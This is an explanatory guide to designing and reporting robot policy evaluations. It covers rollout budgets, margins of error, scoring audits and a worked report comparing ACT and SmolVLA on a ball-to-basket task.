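Suppose a laboratory can run 5,400 simulated rollouts per method on one task, covering three views and three dataset sizes. Success rates are near 60%, and the true rates of policies from the same cell differ by 8 points. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between two methods at one dataset size, averaged over views.

| Training runs per method | Rollouts to choose a checkpoint, per run | Final rollouts per run | Margin (points) |
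|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 20 tests of 10 | 0 | None valid, since luck inflates the scores |
| 27 | 10 tests of 10 | 100 | ±9.6 |
| 27 | 0 | 200 | ±9.0 |
| 54 | 0 | 100 | ±6.4 |
| 108 | 0 | 50 | ±5.0 |

The first plan uses the whole budget to search for a good checkpoint. The other plans could all show that A and B differ at 5 and 25 demonstrations, where the gaps are 15 and 17 points, but none could detect the 2-point gap at 10 demonstrations. A gap has to be about 1.4 times the margin to have an 80% chance of being detected.

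If training takes little compute, more training runs with fewer rollouts each give the narrowest margin of error. Testing to choose a checkpoint is worthwhile only if pilot runs show that the success rate falls late in training. In the final test, each rollout should start from a new state.

A full grid of three dataset sizes and three cameras is efficient because each run counts towards both the size comparison and the camera comparison. Testing three sizes with one camera, then two more cameras at one size, takes only five cells instead of nine. But with 54 runs, that design compares sizes using about 11 runs each, against 18 in the grid, and it can't show whether the best camera changes with the amount of data.

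On a physical robot, 5,400 rollouts at 50 seconds each would take 75 hours. With 300 rollouts per method, or about four hours, the evaluator has to drop some combinations of camera and demonstration count. One camera, three demonstration counts, five training runs per count and 20 rollouts per run give a margin of ±20 points, too wide for the gaps between A and B. Two demonstration counts with ten runs each and 15 rollouts per run give ±14, which is just enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends about 100 real rollouts per combination to estimate a single success rate to within 10 points. That is enough to evaluate one trained policy, but evaluating a training recipe also requires measuring how much results vary between training runs.

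Writing down the plan in advance prevents later choices from favouring one method. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of network in a simulated grid world, recorded its architectures, task, training budget and number of runs in a file before the first run. The file also specified how to generate the 30 seeds, so nobody could replace a seed that gave poor results.

### What to report besides the score

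Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask for an exact description of success, the number of rollouts in each condition, and the dates and order of the tests. They also ask for pictures or descriptions of the starting states, and whether these resemble the demonstrations or deliberately differ from them. The person who designed the behaviour should write the success criterion and somebody else should apply it, to expose gaps in the wording.

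They also ask evaluators to record partial progress by answering yes-or-no questions during each rollout. Their sample report compares two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts and the other in 14, which is too close to show which is better. The first policy failed to grasp the bar, or dropped it, in six of its seven failures. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down elsewhere. These two problems would need quite different fixes.

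Measuring graded progress can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. The sequential test in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which accepts such measures, needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that use only success or failure.

Every interval should be reported with a note on what was resampled. *PonderPounce-WM* (2026), a study of robot memory, states that its intervals account for the choice of test episodes but not for the training seeds or the number of comparisons. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the spread over three training seeds and the interval for the rollouts in separate rows.

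Rollout scores need checking. In Cowling's study, one operator scored all 1,340 rollouts at the robot, knowing which policy was running. A program later used the joint and camera recordings to work out whether the arm had moved, whether the ball had ever been between the gripper's jaws, and whether it was still on the table at the end. Twenty-seven scores conflicted with the recordings. Sixteen successes became failures, including six in which the gripper still held the ball when time ran out and four in which the arm had never moved. Six failures became successes, and five failures changed category.

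Ten of the 27 errors came from pairs of neighbouring rows that the operator had swapped or entered one row off, which didn't change any policy's total. Correcting the other 17 removed a net ten successes, so the errors that changed the totals mostly made the policies look better than they were. The audit could catch only mistakes visible in the recordings, and the operator who made the original scores also judged the 12 doubtful videos.

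Checking only doubtful episodes would miss some scoring errors. For *RoboGrade* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots carry out tasks, reviewers re-examined 756 episodes that its rules had flagged and kept the task-completion label in 73% of them. They also checked 400 random unflagged episodes and changed at least one label in 10%. A small laboratory could ask a colleague who doesn't know which policy produced each episode to re-score a random sample from video, and publish the number of changes.

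### A filled-in report

This example reports Cowling's comparison of ACT and SmolVLA.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and success | An SO-101 arm puts a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds, with two red balls nearby. A ball still in the gripper at 30 seconds is a failure. |
| Recipes | ACT, trained from scratch except for its image encoder: 100,000 steps of 8 frames. SmolVLA, pretrained, with only its action-generating part trained: 20,000 steps of 64 frames. |
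| Demonstrations | Nested subsets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 from one operator, drawn once and shared by both recipes. |
| Training runs | Four seeds per recipe and size, 40 policies in all. |
| Checkpoint | Always the last one. |
| Cameras | One fixed in front and one on the wrist. No other viewpoint tested. |
| Starting states | Ten random placements of the balls inside the area that the demonstrations cover, the same ten for every policy. |
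| Rollouts | Ten per policy, 400 in all. |
| Timing and blinding | ACT on 23–25 September 2026, SmolVLA on 29 September in slightly dimmer light. The operator knew which policy was running. |
| Scoring audit | Every score checked against the recordings, with 27 of 1,340 changed in the whole study. |
| Partial progress | ACT: started 100%, reached the ball 69%, carried it 52%, delivered it 50% (300 rollouts, including extra placements). SmolVLA: 53%, 38%, 29% and 28% (200 rollouts). |
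| Main failures | ACT with few demonstrations closed its gripper beside the ball. SmolVLA's arm never started in 94 of 200 rollouts. |
| Not covered | Other sets of demonstrations, cameras, tasks and training lengths. |

Successes out of ten, listed by seed from 0 to 3:

| Demonstrations | ACT | SmolVLA | ACT's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −2.5 (−12 to 7) |
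| 25 | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 17.5 (−1 to 36) |
| 50 | 2, 6, 6, 4 | 3, 9, 3, 6 | −7.5 (−50 to 35) |
| 100 | 7, 10, 10, 10 | 3, 4, 5, 2 | 57.5 (33 to 82) |
| 200 | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 50 (19 to 81) |

The t intervals use each policy as one observation and are not corrected for the five comparisons. With 100 or 200 demonstrations, ACT succeeded more often than SmolVLA on this task under these recipes. With 50 or fewer, the results don't show which is better.
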